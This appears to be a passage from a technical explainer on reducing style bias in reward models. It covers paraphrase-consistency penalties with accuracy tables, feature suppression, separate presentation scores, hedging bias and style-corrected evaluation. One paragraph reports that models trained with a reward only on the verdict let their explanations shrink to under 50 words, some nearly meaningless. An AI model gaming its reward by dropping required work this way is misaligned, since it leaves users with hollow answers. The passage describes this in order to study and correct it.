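Researchers can also train on the original and its rewrite together. Wu and colleagues used a collection of answers that people had scored in their original form, and had a language model paraphrase each one. They tried giving the paraphrase the same target score as the original. They also tried penalising the reward model for scoring the two versions differently:

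loss = (score of original − human score)² + 10 × (score of original − score of paraphrase)²

The first term keeps the reward model close to the human scores, and the second makes it less sensitive to wording. The table shows the model's accuracy on the original test pairs, then after the changes to wording and format.

| Test questions | Standard training | Same target for both | Penalty for different scores |
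|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category, but raised it on the changed pairs in every category except safety. Some of the lost accuracy may have depended on shortcuts such as the boxed maths answers. The researchers also used the reward models to select or train on the best of 64 answers. LLM judges preferred the results from the model trained with the penalty to those from the standard model in up to 59% of comparisons.

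With neutral rewriting, people would judge the rewrites instead, but the penalty could work the same way. The penalty would also make silent corrections more harmful. If the rewriter changed 96 to 90, the penalty would train the reward model to give both figures the same score, even though it needs to tell them apart.

Pairs of answers with the same content can also help correct a reward model that has already been trained. The method in *SteerRM* (2026) compares markdown and plain versions of the same answer to find the internal features that respond to markdown, then suppresses those features during scoring. Researchers who rewrite answers for raters would already have many such pairs.

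### A separate signal for presentation

Labels from neutral rewrites don't directly reward useful presentation, such as the tables of treatment risks discussed earlier. A reward model trained on the original answers with these labels can still reward a table when it accompanies good content, but not if developers rewrite every answer before scoring it.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more extreme example of what happens to a feature that training doesn't reward. The models had to explain a decision and then give a true-or-false verdict, but the reward depended only on the verdict. Their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost meaningless. People reading a faithful neutral rewrite could tell that an explanation was missing, but not that a table was missing if the answer still included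 its facts.

Developers could therefore collect a second set of labels for answers with the same content but different presentation. For *RMGAP*, a language model wrote prompts that imply a preferred style without naming it. Developers could ask people to judge answers to similar prompts. The two kinds of label could train separate scores:

total score = content score of rewrite + λ × presentation score of original

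The weight λ controls how much presentation matters. Suppose the correct boiling-water answer leads by 2 points on content, and presentation scores can differ by at most 1 point. Any λ below 2 then keeps the correct answer ahead. A poem would need to be scored differently, because rewriting it neutrally removes most of what the user wanted.

A presentation score wouldn't fix a bias against hedges, because the rewrite keeps them as content. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. To reduce this bias, they compared the models' internal representations of hedged and direct answers and removed the component that distinguished them. Average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench stayed at 70.1%.

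### Testing a reward model that ignores style

A reward model trained on neutral labels may seem worse when researchers test it on ordinary preference data. If raters chose a long answer partly for its length, and the model ignores length, its rankings will differ from some of their choices even when it scores the content well.

The *WorldPM* researchers address this by adding a style correction to the test. Let D be the difference between the reward model's scores for two answers, and let z₁ to z₄ be their differences in length, lists, headings and bold type, calculated much as in Chatbot Arena's correction. The combined prediction is

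R = αD + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄

They fit α and the β values to the human choices in the test data. The β terms then account for the raters' style preferences, so the reward model is penalized less for scoring style differently. Setting every β to zero gives the result without this correction.

The correction made little difference on carefully controlled expert labels, but a substantial one on votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from GPT-4. The difference grew as the reward models were trained on more data and relied less on style. After the correction, the largest model did better than a medium-sized one on the human labels, but still slightly worse on GPT-4's labels.

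The β terms can also absorb some of the effect of content, as in Chatbot Arena's correction. Researchers who already collect labels on neutral rewrites could set some of those labels aside and check whether the reward model's scores for the original answers agree with them. They would use only pairs whose rewrites had passed a claim-by-claim check.
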